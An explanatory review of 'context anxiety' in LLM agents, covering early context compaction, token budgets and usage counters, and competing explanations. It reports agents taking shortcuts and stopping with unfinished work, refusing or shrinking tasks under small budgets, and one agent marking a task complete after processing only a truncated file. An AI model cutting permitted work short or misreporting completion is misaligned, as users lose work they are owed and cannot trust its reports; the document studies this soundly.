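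The four models were GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. NVIDIA tested them on two benchmarks. OfficeQA Pro v2 has 90 questions about the income and spending of the US government, which an agent answers by searching a large collection of documents. MLE-bench Lite has 22 machine learning competitions in which the agent inspects data, writes and debugs code, and submits predictions.

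On the document questions, GPT-6.1 Sol gained most from managing its own context. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, it scored 56%, compared with 21% when the harness managed the context. Kimi also did better than its harness baseline at small budgets, while DeepSeek improved less and Opus did worse. The differences shrank as the budgets grew, and they were much smaller on the competitions, probably because those tasks need far less context. NOOA may help keep that need low, since it shows the model only a short preview of a large dataset and keeps the full data in a variable.

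### When the models first compacted

GPT, Kimi and DeepSeek compacted in 42 to 53% of tasks, and Opus in 4%. Devoto and colleagues then ran the models without the 85% instruction. They describe no other change, so the models could presumably still see the usage indicator. The table gives the median share of the budget in use when a model first compacted during a task. The last two columns convert the shares from the runs without the instruction into tokens.

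| Model | Budget | With the instruction | Without it | In use, without it | Still free, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | about 84% | 29% | 37,000 | 91,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% | 40% | 102,000 | 154,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | almost never compacted | 16% | 20,000 | 108,000 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's timing changed less. The budgets in the table differ, so the figures don't show whether Kimi or DeepSeek tends to compact earlier.

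A false count probably didn't cause this behaviour. When Opus first compacted, it had typically used about 20,000 tokens and could see that most of its budget was free. It could still have overestimated the task, but it would have had to expect another 108,000 tokens of work. That isn't absurd in a document search, because the agent doesn't know how many files it will have to open.

But a model can compact early for reasons other than an expected shortage of context. It may have no further use for a long document, or it may be shortening its history to save money or avoid context rot. Devoto and colleagues report when the models compacted, but not what the models wrote about their remaining context, so the results can't distinguish a mistaken forecast of a shortage from these other reasons. Busch and colleagues cite *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) for the finding that open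 models don't detect when their own context has degraded unless prompted to check. That study used other models, so it is only weak evidence against context rot as the reason Kimi and DeepSeek compacted early.

The medians may also exaggerate how much earlier the models acted within any one task, because they include only tasks in which the model compacted. Suppose a question takes 45,000 tokens. With a budget of 128,000, usage never reaches 85%, so a model that follows the instruction never compacts and the question is left out of the median. Without the instruction, the model might compact at 35,000 tokens, which would add a value of 27%. The median could therefore fall partly because it now includes short tasks. Comparing only tasks in which the model compacted both times would avoid this problem.

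A single instruction about timing made most of the models wait, so early compaction looks like a default that developers can easily change. Cognition had a harder time overriding Sonnet 4.5's habits in Devin. The two cases differ in more than the model, since Cognition was trying to stop shortcuts and unfinished work, while NVIDIA only asked its models to postpone compaction.

Prompts also explain why Opus 5.5 seems so inconsistent between studies. It rarely compacted under NVIDIA's 85% instruction but did so regularly for Busch and colleagues, whose prompt recommended it after each substantial piece of work. In their study, it always compacted at the end of an exercise or problem, at around 50,000 to 80,000 tokens, or 5 to 8% of a 1-million-token window. When it did compact in NVIDIA's test, it had used about 20,000 tokens, or 16% of the window, so neither a fixed percentage nor a fixed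 number of tokens fits both studies. The end of a piece of work explains its timing better, at least when the prompt recommends compacting then.

According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, most methods compact at a fixed token count and may interrupt a chain of reasoning while the model still needs the text it is about to lose. An agent that compacts at 40% because it has just finished comparing two documents may lose less than one that waits until 85% and is halfway through a calculation.

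### What early compaction cost

At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the timing instruction than when the harness managed the context. That is about seven of the 90 questions. GPT and Opus showed no comparable change.

With so few questions, a gap of this size could arise by chance. If a model answers half of the 90 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

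√(0.5 × 0.5 / 90) ≈ 0.053,

or 5.3 points, and the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 7.5 points. However, the loss appeared in two models and at more than one budget, and both versions answered the same questions, so chance is less likely than this calculation suggests. Devoto and colleagues themselves warn that small differences on these benchmarks may not be significant. GPT's gain of 35 points at 32,000 tokens is much too large to dismiss in this way.

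The 8-point difference from the harness can't be attributed to timing alone, because the harness also chose which events to summarise and always kept the latest ten. Kimi and DeepSeek may have lost accuracy by acting early, by removing the wrong events, or both. Comparing each model with and without the instruction would better measure the effect of timing.

Early compaction could plausibly cause such a loss. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), each later compaction starts from the previous summary and can only lose more information. An agent that compacts early also has to choose what to keep when it has the least information about the rest of the task. For example, it might reduce a table of customs revenue to a single total, then need the figure for one port ten steps later.

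In NOOA that figure would still be in the archive, but the model would have to detect that it was missing. GPT retrieved archived content after 19% of its compactions, compared with 7% for Kimi and 3% for DeepSeek. The rate for Opus was 14%, but it compacted too rarely for this to be reliable. Kimi and DeepSeek, the two models that lost accuracy, had the lowest retrieval rates. This suggests that early compaction does less harm when a model checks its archive, but four models are too few to establish that. A high retrieval rate could also mean that a model had removed text it still needed.

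Early compaction can also save many tokens, because every later request is shorter. If an agent replaces 22,000 tokens with a 2,000-token summary and has 30 turns left, it avoids reading 600,000 tokens. With five turns left, the same summary would save 100,000. At a budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi read 41% fewer tokens in total when it managed its own context, and scored 43% instead of 41%. At 64,000, it read about 11% fewer and scored 57% instead of 52%.

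Using fewer tokens doesn't always lower the bill. Providers store their computation for the start of a prompt and charge less for that part if it hasn't changed. When a model edits its history, the provider normally has to process everything after the edit again, at full price. Busch and colleagues found that self-management cut the cost of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by around half on a set of mixed sessions, while similar behaviour in Claude Fable 5.1 saved almost nothing, mainly because stored input cost a tenth of the normal price for Astra and a fortieth for Fable.

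Opus 5.5 compacted early and still did well. In the agent built by Busch and colleagues, it cost 34% less than in the cheapest Claude Code setting they tested, with about the same success. They ran only three of these sessions for each setting, but every session in their agent cost less than every session in Claude Code. An operator who pays for the tokens might want the early compaction that NVIDIA calls context anxiety.

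### What the models did at the first warning

In runs with a budget of 64,000 tokens, Devoto and colleagues followed each model from the first warning until it either compacted its context or submitted an answer that the harness accepted. Opus usually acknowledged the warning and returned an answer, while the other three models mostly compacted. GPT read the documentation of the context functions before compacting in 69% of cases, and DeepSeek inspected its event history first in 46%. Kimi compacted immediately in 49%.

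This wrapping up resembles Cognition's description of Devin more than early compaction does, although NVIDIA's report doesn't call it context anxiety. The important difference from Devin's case is that the warning was true. An agent that stops because its context is nearly full hasn't misjudged its remaining room, but it may still be wrong to stop.

NVIDIA's report doesn't say exactly when the warning arrives, but suppose it comes when the agent has used 58,000 of its 64,000 tokens. If the agent has already found both budget figures it needs and only has to subtract one from the other, an answer of a few hundred tokens fits easily. Compacting first would add a step and might lose one of the figures, so it makes sense to answer first.

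If the agent still has to read a 15,000-token document, the 6,000 tokens it has left aren't enough. It could make room, however, because it has a function for exactly that. How much room depends on how strongly it compacts. If U is the number of tokens in use, B the budget and f the factor by which a compaction shrinks the next request, the room afterwards is

R = B − U / f.

The table applies this to the median factor for each model, which covers compactions at all budgets.

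| Model | Median factor | Next request after compacting at 58,000 | Room left in a 64,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.7 | 15,700 | 48,300 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.1 | 27,600 | 36,400 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.8 | 32,200 | 31,800 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.5 | 38,700 | 25,300 |

Even Opus, which shrank its context least, would have room for the document, so answering at the warning would be premature. Answering at that point makes more sense if the remaining work needs all the evidence at once. For example, an agent comparing 55,000 tokens of figures line by line can't summarise them without losing the details it is comparing, so a rough answer may be the best it can do.

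It is unclear how many of Opus's answers were premature. According to Furgale and colleagues, NOOA checks whether a result has the required type, such as a number or a piece of text, so an accepted answer isn't necessarily correct. Devoto and colleagues don't report how often the answers after a warning were right. Opus scored lower at small budgets than it did when the harness compacted for it and let it continue, which suggests that some of its answers came too soon. But requests that exceeded the limit could also have lowered its score, because the harness then deleted the oldest events without summarising them.

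The test also makes stopping easier than it would be in a long coding job. An agent can always offer a best guess to a factual question, but one that has half rewritten a billing program has nothing comparable to hand over, and it might react differently to the same warning. Devoto and colleagues shrank the context budget to imitate longer tasks, and they acknowledge that this doesn't reproduce every feature of long work.

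### Could training have taught the models thrift?

Devoto and colleagues suggest that models compact early because many have learned in training to keep their context short. They give the example of Kimi K3, whose developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. An attempt that exceeded the token budget for its problem received a reward of −1. Devoto and colleagues didn't test whether this penalty made Kimi compact early, and they note that they don't know how any of the four models was trained.

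Penalties of this kind are common. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka explains that developers can use them to create the effort settings that many models offer, with a strong penalty on length for low effort and a mild one or none for high effort. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) compares each successful attempt with others at the same problem and deducts reward if it is much longer. The coding agent in *FrogNano* (2026) receives a reward that depends on n, the number of tokens it has written:

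R = 1 if n ≤ N, and R = 1 − α ln(n/N) if n > N.

N is the length a solution can reach without penalty, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to completed attempts that succeed. If α were 0.1, a solution twice as long as N would receive about 0.93 instead of 1.

However, these penalties don't directly reward a short context. The penalties in *MiMo-V2.6* and *FrogNano* count the tokens the model writes, and the one in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a paper on a relative of the DeepSeek model in NVIDIA's test, counts only reasoning tokens. Most of what fills an agent's context in a document search is text from tools. A model that replaces 40,000 tokens of documents with a 1,500-token summary has written 1,500 extra tokens, so a penalty on written tokens slightly discourages compaction. The suggestion works better for Kimi if its training budget counted the whole history,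 or if the model generalised from writing less to keeping less.

Another rule in *FrogNano* fits early compaction better. An agent that solves its task but reaches the maximum context length, or another limit such as the number of turns, gets a reward of only 0.5. This could teach a model to compact before it reaches the limit, or to submit an answer as soon as it gets close. There is no evidence that the developers of the four models in NVIDIA's test used this rule.

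An explanation based on a general habit of saving tokens would also have to account for the differences between models. Opus compacted earliest in NVIDIA's examples when it had no timing instruction, yet almost never compacted when it had one. The habit might produce the first result, but the second shows that a timing instruction easily overrides it. GPT's timing was steadier. Devoto and colleagues speculate that OpenAI may have trained it to manage its own context, since Codex has an experimental mode with a similar function. Such training would teach GPT when to compact, which is different from penalizing length.

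Researchers could test the idea on DeepSeek V4 without training a new model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the developers used different length penalties and context windows for each of the model's three reasoning modes. Raschka notes that the "Think Max" mode had a milder penalty and a longer window than "Think High". If length penalties teach a model to use fewer tokens, the model should compact earlier in Think High when it isn't told when to compact. However, Think Max also comes with an instruction to reason as thoroughly as possible, which alone might delay compaction. To rule out that effect, researchers could train two copies of a small open model that differ only in the length penalty, and give both the same documents, budget and usage indicator.

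## Budgets set by the developer: task budgets and usage counters

Developers sometimes want an agent to wrap up, though Cognition treated Sonnet 4.5's habit of doing so early as a fault. If a customer pays a fixed price for a security review, a short report on the main problems is more useful than a review that the harness cuts off mid-file. Anthropic's task budgets let a developer give Claude a token allowance for one task, and the API shows the model a countdown of the tokens left. Anthropic wants the model to use this countdown to pace its work and "finish gracefully", by summarising its findings and reporting its progress before the allowance runs out.

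The beta's identifier contains the date 13 March 2026. Anthropic made the beta public with Claude Opus 4.7, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) covered on 16 April. Claude Code doesn't support task budgets, so developers have to call the API from their own harness to use them.

| | Token-budget notices | Task budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the total | Anthropic, through the size of the window | The developer, at 20,000 tokens or more |
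| What the number measures | Room left in the context window | Tokens left for the current task |
| When it updates | After each tool call | As the model writes and reads tool results |
| What happens at zero | The context window is full | The model should have finished, but nothing stops it |

Anthropic calls the task budget advisory. Claude may exceed it when stopping partway through an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. Developers who want a hard limit can cap the output of each request, but that cap doesn't cover the whole task.

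The displayed number therefore no longer shows how much context is left. If a model has a 1-million-token window and a task budget of 64,000 tokens, the counter may show 5,000 tokens remaining when more than 900,000 are free in the window. A model that stops at that point is doing what the developer asked.

A low budget can also make a model give up before it has done much work. In June 2026, Anthropic warned that Claude may refuse a task, sharply reduce its scope or stop with a partial result if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. Anthropic does not say how often this happens. The warning is relevant to context anxiety because it describes a model stopping early in response to a budget that nothing enforces.

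### How the countdown falls

Anthropic illustrates the arithmetic with a security audit that has a budget of 100,000 tokens. The model checks the project's dependencies, searches the code for a risky function and writes a report. This takes three requests, and the harness resends the whole history each time.

| Request | Tokens sent by the harness | New tool output | Written by the model | Counted | Remaining |
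|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 7,800 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | 13,000 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The countdown falls only by the tokens that are new to the model, not by the resent history. This makes a large difference in longer tasks. If an agent adds 5,000 tokens in each of 40 requests, the countdown falls by 200,000, but the harness resends about 3.9 million tokens of history. A developer who based the budget on the total tokens sent would set it far too high.

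Anthropic advises developers to first run typical tasks without a budget and add up the tokens that the model writes and its tools return in each one. It suggests starting with a budget at the 99th percentile of those totals, which would have covered 99 out of 100 tasks.

### When the number differs from what the developer intended

The countdown falls at about the same rate as the context window fills until something, such as compaction, shortens the history. Suppose a task has a budget of 300,000 tokens and has used 180,000 when the API compacts the history to a 10,000-token summary. Most of the window is free again, but the countdown stays near 120,000 because the budget measures work done. The count in a notice like those Sonnet 4.5 receives would rise after the same compaction.

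If the developer's own harness compacts the history, the API can't determine how many tokens the deleted messages used, so the developer has to supply the number of tokens left in a field called "remaining". In Anthropic's example, the budget is 128,000 tokens and the deleted messages used 45,000, so the field should be 83,000. If the developer leaves it out, the model sees 45,000 more tokens than the developer intended.

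A developer can also make the opposite mistake, by lowering "remaining" after every request while still resending the full history. The API then subtracts the same tokens twice. If B is the budget, S the tokens used so far and P the part of S used before the current request, the countdown shows

(B − P) − S instead of B − S.

At the end of the audit, the countdown would show 100,000 − 11,800 − 19,000 = 69,200 tokens instead of the correct 81,000. In a task with many short requests, P is almost as large as S, so the countdown reaches zero when the agent has used only about half its budget.

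In June 2026, Anthropic warned that this mistake makes Claude wrap up too early. Developers could easily blame the model, because the API showed the countdown to Claude but didn't include it in responses.

Follow-up messages cause another discrepancy. A new user message is supposed to start a fresh budget, but according to Anthropic's documentation in November 2026, the countdown still includes earlier work that remains in the context. Suppose an agent uses 97,000 of its 100,000 tokens and reports its progress, and the user replies "Continue." The user expects the agent to have another 100,000 tokens, but the countdown shows about 3,000, which gives the model good reason to stop again. Raising the total to 197,000 would correct the display, but the next request would cost more because changing the prompt loses the discount for stored input.

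### Counters that builders add

Claude Code shows context usage to the user but not to the model. The plugin *context-awareness*, by hesreallyhim, copies the figure into the model's input. In a typical notice, the context is 32% full, each tool call has used 0.38% on average, and about 179 calls remain.

The plugin measures usage against the point at which Claude Code compacts, so it doesn't overstate the room left when compaction happens before the window is full. It also estimates roughly how many tool calls a task will take, such as 5 to 15 for a small feature. The model can then compare the work left with the room left, both measured in tool calls. An average can mislead, though, because one test run that fills 5% of the window uses as much room as 13 average calls.

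The plugin also gives instructions that change with the percentage. From 70%, Claude should be brief and save its work often, and from 90% it should wrap up and warn the user before accepting new work. An agent that winds down at 90% may be responding to the instruction rather than the number. hesreallyhim quotes Claude as claiming that the estimate of remaining calls guides its decisions most, but doesn't compare sessions with and without the plugin.

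*Task budgets countdown* describes a similar feature in Bernstein, a program that coordinates coding agents. The feature adds a line to each user message with the tokens, dollars and steps remaining. Bernstein kills the agent's process when the budget runs out, so an agent that hasn't finished by then may leave its work half done.

### Budgets in Codex and in research

In April 2026, OpenAI added a /goal command to Codex that keeps the agent working until it judges its goal complete or uses up its token budget (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). The harness automatically adds prompts at the end of a turn, which can send the agent back to work if it stops before reaching the goal.

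Codex also has an optional budget for a whole session, including any helper agents. OpenAI added it in June and July 2026, according to *Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026). By default, Codex reminds the model of the remaining budget at every 10% interval and again after a compaction. When the budget runs out, each agent finishes its current response and stops. Because all the agents share one budget, the remaining budget can fall while an agent is waiting for a test to finish.

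This budget counts weighted tokens. For example, developers can count each input token as a tenth of a token because input is cheaper than output. If 16,384 weighted tokens remain, the model could then write 16,384 tokens or read 163,840, but the reminder shows only the weighted figure.

Researchers use other counting rules. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) counts only what the agent writes, not tool output. The table applies these rules to Anthropic's audit and leaves out system prompts and tool definitions.

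| What counts | Used | Left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New text and tool output (Anthropic) | 19,000 | 81,000 |
| Only what the agent writes (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents*) | 15,000 | 85,000 |
| All input and output in every request (Codex's default weights) | 35,820 | 64,180 |
| The same, with input counted at a tenth (Codex) | 17,082 | 82,918 |

All four figures are correct under their own rules, but a model trained with one rule could misjudge how much work it can do under another.

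Some budgets count actions instead of tokens. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex a limited number of model calls and showed them an update each time they used another tenth of it. *R³-Bench* (2026) counts the commands an agent runs across a set of problems. When the budget runs out, it blocks further commands but still lets the agent submit its answers.

Codex also has an experimental mode that reports remaining capacity with every model call. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.153.0*, suggests that this could help the model pace itself or compact early. Some models in NVIDIA's test did compact early when shown a usage indicator.

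### Does showing a budget help?

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that it did. The researchers compared agents with and without a "Budget Tracker" under the same limits. The tracker shows an agent how many tool calls it has used and how many remain. It also advises the agent at the start on how to use tools at different budget levels.

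| Test | Model | Limit on tool calls | Success without tracker | With tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 per tool | 12.6% | 14.6% |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
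| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

Without the tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro made only about 14 of a possible 100 searches in the web research test. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the agent deciding that it had found enough or was stuck. Its context window wasn't full, and it had no countdown to react to. With the tracker, accuracy kept rising as the budget grew, so a visible budget can encourage an agent to continue when plenty remains.

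The largest gain came in software repair, where the limit was tight. Agents used about 46 of their 50 calls with or without the tracker. Without the tracker, allowing ten more calls raised the success rate from 36.8% to 53.2%, which suggests that many agents had been close to finishing when they hit the limit. The tracker probably helped by getting them to finish in time. Anthropic hopes for the same benefit from task budgets, though it doesn't enforce them as hard limits.

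The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number, because the tracker also added advice, and even the extra text might have affected the results. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) controlled for the extra text with a placebo, a neutral sentence of similar length that described the task as part of a batch of evaluations. In its main test, an open model, qwen3-coder-30B, was used to repair 136 short programs four times under each condition. The budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

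| Sentence in the prompt | Limit enforced | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% |
| Budget | No | 76.5% |
| None | Yes | 53.5% |
| Neutral | Yes | 60.7% |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% |

With the limit enforced, announcing the budget raised the success rate by 4.4 points compared with saying nothing, but a neutral placebo sentence raised it by 7.2 points. Without the placebo, the researchers might have concluded that the announcement helped. Compared with the placebo, it lowered the rate by 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 0.7. When the budget covered only one attempt, the loss was 4.2 points, and the interval just excluded zero.

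This weakens the case that the number itself produced the Budget Tracker's gains. But the 18.6-point gain in software repair is much larger than the effect of the neutral sentence. Liu and colleagues also counted tool calls, which an agent can plan more easily than tokens, and their agents could choose what to inspect and when to stop. Testing the tracker against neutral text, and against the same advice without a count, would show which part helped.

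Nabi and colleagues also tried a running countdown, which is closer to Anthropic's notices and task budgets. The success rate was 58.0% with the countdown and 58.7% with a neutral line at each turn. Each version had only 138 runs, so the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, and a moderate benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed.

The condition with a stated but unenforced budget is a rare test of how a model responds to a falsely low number. In 121 of its 544 runs, the model continued until it hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, 26 times the budget in its prompt. But it had little opportunity to stop early, because the harness returned the test results and requested another program after each failed attempt, and the model could end the run only by replying three times without code. The repairs were also short, so the result doesn't rule out early stopping in an agent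 that has worked for an hour and can decide when the job is done.

Even if a countdown is accurate, the agent still has to estimate how much work is left. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working without a budget on four kinds of task, including software repair and warehouse management. They then replayed each run step by step, showed the same model how much it had used so far, and asked it to estimate how much more it needed or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated it.

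The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run when the model rated success as impossible would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

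## Do these behaviours follow the true remaining context or a mistaken belief?

The true remaining context can't by itself explain Devin's early stopping, because the stopping went away when Cognition used a larger window, even though the true remaining context was unchanged. The other cases are harder to decide, and they don't all concern the same behaviour.

| Case | What "context anxiety" means | True remaining context | Displayed remaining context | What the model appeared to believe | What it did | How well known |
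|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin with Sonnet 4.5 (Cognition) | Cutting work short near a supposed limit | "Plenty", with no figure | Probably a running count from the API | That little room was left | Took shortcuts, left tasks unfinished | First-hand report without rates; the display is an inference |
| Anthropic's harness with Sonnet 4.5 | Wrapping up near a supposed limit | Most of the window after each compaction | Probably a running count from the API | That the limit was near | Wrapped up early despite compaction | First-hand report without rates or a controlled comparison |
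| Tower of Hanoi, six models (Igbinedion and colleagues) | Giving up because the answer seems too long | Enough up to 10 disks; doubtful at 12 | No running count | That the answer was too long to write out | Gave up or shortened the answer | Measured, but with an unreliable judge and no test of the cause |
| Document search with Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 5.5 (Devoto and colleagues) | Compacting while space remains | Typically 60 to 84% of the budget | Probably the true figure | Unknown | Summarised its history and kept working | Timing measured, reasons untested |

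### One name, three behaviours

In Devin and in Anthropic's harness, agents cut corners or stopped partway through a job near what they took to be the limit. In the puzzle study, models responded that an answer was too long to write when almost all of their context windows were still unused. NVIDIA's models shortened their history early and carried on with the task.

Each behaviour needs its own test of whether the model made a mistake. Stopping early in Devin was a mistake if the rest of the work would have fitted in the remaining context, or if the harness was about to free up space. Refusing to write out a puzzle solution is a mistake if the solution fits within the output limit. Early compaction doesn't end the task, so it does harm only if the summary omits something the agent needs later.

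Agents also stop early for reasons unrelated to how many tokens they have left. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a budget of 5 million tokens to turn their own abilities into reusable programs that take little compute to run. One agent opened an input file, and the tool returned only the beginning, with a warning that it had cut the output. The agent ignored the warning, concluded that the file held 49 items when it held millions, answered those 49 and marked the task complete. It had almost 4.95 million tokens left. This agent underestimated the work, which is the opposite of the error that Igbinedion and colleagues propose, but a study that only counted unfinished tasks would group it with Devin.

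### Four explanations

An agent stops for lack of room when the context it believes remains, B, is smaller than the number of tokens it estimates it needs, N̂. The true values are R and N. The agent could stop early because either estimate is wrong, because it applies an overcautious rule to good estimates, or because of a habit that involves no estimate.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What should reduce early stopping |
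|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | B and N̂ are about right, but the model keeps a large safety margin | An instruction to use more of the window |
| Misjudged window | B is far below R | A correct count of the remaining tokens |
| Misjudged task | N̂ is far above N | A correct figure for the remaining work |
| Trained habit | A long history, or signs that a project is nearly finished, set off the wrap-up | Removing those cues, or further training |

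A cautious policy adds a margin m, so the rule becomes "stop if B < N̂ + m". Suppose an agent knows it has 80,000 tokens left (B) and the rest of the job needs 18,000 (N̂). With a margin of 10,000 it continues, and with a margin of 70,000 it stops. In the second case it stops even though both figures are correct, so correcting its beliefs wouldn't help.

### A correct count with a cautious policy

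NVIDIA's test is the best evidence for this explanation. The models compacted early even though they could see how much of their budget was left, and an instruction changed when most of them compacted, as would be expected if compacting early were a policy.

Other work confirms that a model can time its actions by a displayed token count. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) let models edit their own context as a file. In one experiment, they included the current context size in every tool result and told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compact its context whenever it exceeded a threshold of 16,000, 24,000 or 32,000 tokens. They found that users could steer the model's context management with such instructions.

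However, the models may have compacted for reasons other than an expected shortage. If training taught some of them to save tokens, as Devoto and colleagues suggest, those models would compact early out of habit.

A cautious policy also fits much of what Cognition saw in Sonnet 4.5, including its return to normal behaviour with the larger window. The main thing it doesn't explain is why, as Cognition claims, the model's figures for its remaining tokens were always too low, since a model can be cautious without any false belief. However, it is unclear whether the model acted on those figures or only produced them when asked.

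### A wrong belief about the window

If Devin's requests carried no token counts, Sonnet 4.5 had to estimate its usage from the text. Shao and colleagues tested how well models do this by giving three of them the same 50 inputs and asking how many tokens each input contained. They sometimes inserted a correct count a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. GPT-5.4 came closest to the true lengths, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low.

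A model that underestimates its usage overestimates its remaining room, which is the opposite of what Cognition reported for Sonnet 4.5. The two models may differ, and the inputs seem to have been much shorter than a Devin session, since the researchers quote estimates of around 10,000 tokens for the longer ones. Still, the result does not support the idea that Claude models generally overestimate how full their context windows are.

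The same test may help explain why Sonnet 4.5's wrong figures were so precise. On longer inputs, the models repeatedly gave certain values, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400 tokens. Shao and colleagues suspect that the models picked up these numbers from token counts in their training data. Correct counts improved the estimates, and helped more when they appeared closer to the point where the model had to answer. Sonnet 4.5 should therefore have been able to estimate well if it received a notice after every tool call.

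Giving a model a false token count directly tests the role of belief. Few researchers have done this, and their results don't show much early stopping. Nabi and colleagues told a coding model that it had 1,532 tokens for a repair but didn't enforce the limit. The model used 9,281 tokens per run on average, about six times the stated budget. With no stated budget, it used 10,088.

That is a saving of 8%, or about 439,000 tokens over 544 runs, but it probably doesn't come from the model trying to use fewer tokens. With the budget sentence, 15 fewer runs reached the hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, which could account for up to 600,000 tokens. The model also repaired about 16 more programs. The whole saving could therefore come from runs that succeeded instead of repeating failed attempts until they reached the limit.

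In a similar test, *Agent in a Bottle* still told agents their budget but let them continue after they had used it up. Some agents then did much better, which means they had been running past the stated limit, not stopping short of it. Others still fell short of what the underlying model could do when asked directly.

Sonnet 4.5 completed its tasks in the user experiment despite being shown a falsely low token count. The Reddit complaints about a fixed low number remain unconfirmed.

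None of these tests closely resembles Devin. The tasks were short or the agents had little freedom to stop, and no test gave a false count that fell steadily during an hour of work. The tests still weaken the general claim that a low count is enough to make a model give up.

### A wrong belief about the task

An agent with a correct count could still stop early because it overestimates the work left. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that coding agents instead underestimated their token use. Their prompt contained a worked example that might have anchored them to a small number, so the researchers repeated the test without it.

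Most models then failed to follow the instructions. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still produced estimates, but these tracked actual use much less closely than before. The researchers concluded that the example hadn't caused the low estimates. The finding is relevant to Devin because it concerns the same model and the same kind of work.

Lin and colleagues found the same tendency in agents that were partway through a task and knew their usage so far. In their successful runs on software repairs, the true remaining usage fell inside the model's predicted range for 44% of GPT-5.2's estimates, 30% of Claude Opus 4.7's, 22% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 7% of Qwen3 235B's. With errors this frequent, a model will sometimes overestimate a task even if it usually underestimates. Misjudging the task could therefore explain occasional early stops, but it does not explain a regular pattern well.

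The Tower of Hanoi study is the exception, but the overestimates it found were too small to explain most of the refusals. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) also found that three smaller models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, made larger errors in this kind of counting as their output grew. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was much better at counting words than tokens.

A stated estimate may also differ from whatever guides the model's behaviour. *How Much is Left?* (2026) looks for an estimate inside the network instead. For an answer of T tokens, the researchers recorded the model's internal state after each token t and used it to predict how many tokens were still to come:

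r = T − t.

They conclude that models encode this number in a form that a simple linear calculation can recover. So a model may have some information about the length of its answer without writing down a number.

This method could show whether a model expects a long answer before it gives up, but it measures the length of the answer the model is going to write, which isn't always the length the task requires. If a model is about to list 50 moves and stop, an accurate reading would be 50 moves, even if the full solution has 1,023.

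### A habit that needs no estimate

A model could also wrap up because its situation resembles the end of the tasks it was trained on, without comparing the remaining work with the remaining context. A long history, a summary in place of the early messages, or a list of finished features might be enough to trigger this.

Anthropic's harness provides some support for this, because Sonnet 4.5 still stopped early with compaction, though rushing before each compaction would also explain that. Better support comes from the agents that started a new session and immediately declared a half-built website finished.

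The user experiment with Sonnet 4.5 supports the same conclusion, because the model failed after earlier exchanges about coding but not after a long stretch of unrelated text. If a habit was responsible, the content of the history triggered it rather than the length.

Cognition's workaround enlarged the window without changing the history, so the improvement is strong evidence against a habit that depends only on the history. A habit triggered by the displayed number of remaining tokens could still explain it. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned to write closing summaries whenever that number is low, regardless of how much work is left.

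Such a habit looks much like a cautious policy, but the two lead to different behaviour when very little work remains. Suppose the count shows 40,000 tokens left and the agent has only a one-line correction to make. An agent that compares the remaining work with the remaining tokens would make the correction, unless it kept an enormous safety margin, while an agent with a fixed habit would start its closing summary anyway.

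In the puzzles, the history was too short to act as a cue, but the task itself could have been a cue. Models often write "and so on" instead of completing a long list, and a request for 1,023 moves can prompt the same response. The fine-tuning experiment shows that training on different examples can make such remarks rarer, but not that they began as a habit, because training could also change a model's estimate of what a task needs.

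### What fits which model

The evidence suggests that Sonnet 4.5 responds to the apparent size of its context window rather than to the true remaining context. This could be a cautious policy, a habit linked to a low count, or a belief that too little room remains. Cognition's account supports the last explanation, but it relies on estimates that Cognition didn't publish. The model is less likely to have overestimated the task, since its predictions on other coding work were low. Anthropic's trouble with compaction suggests that the content of the history also affected the behaviour.

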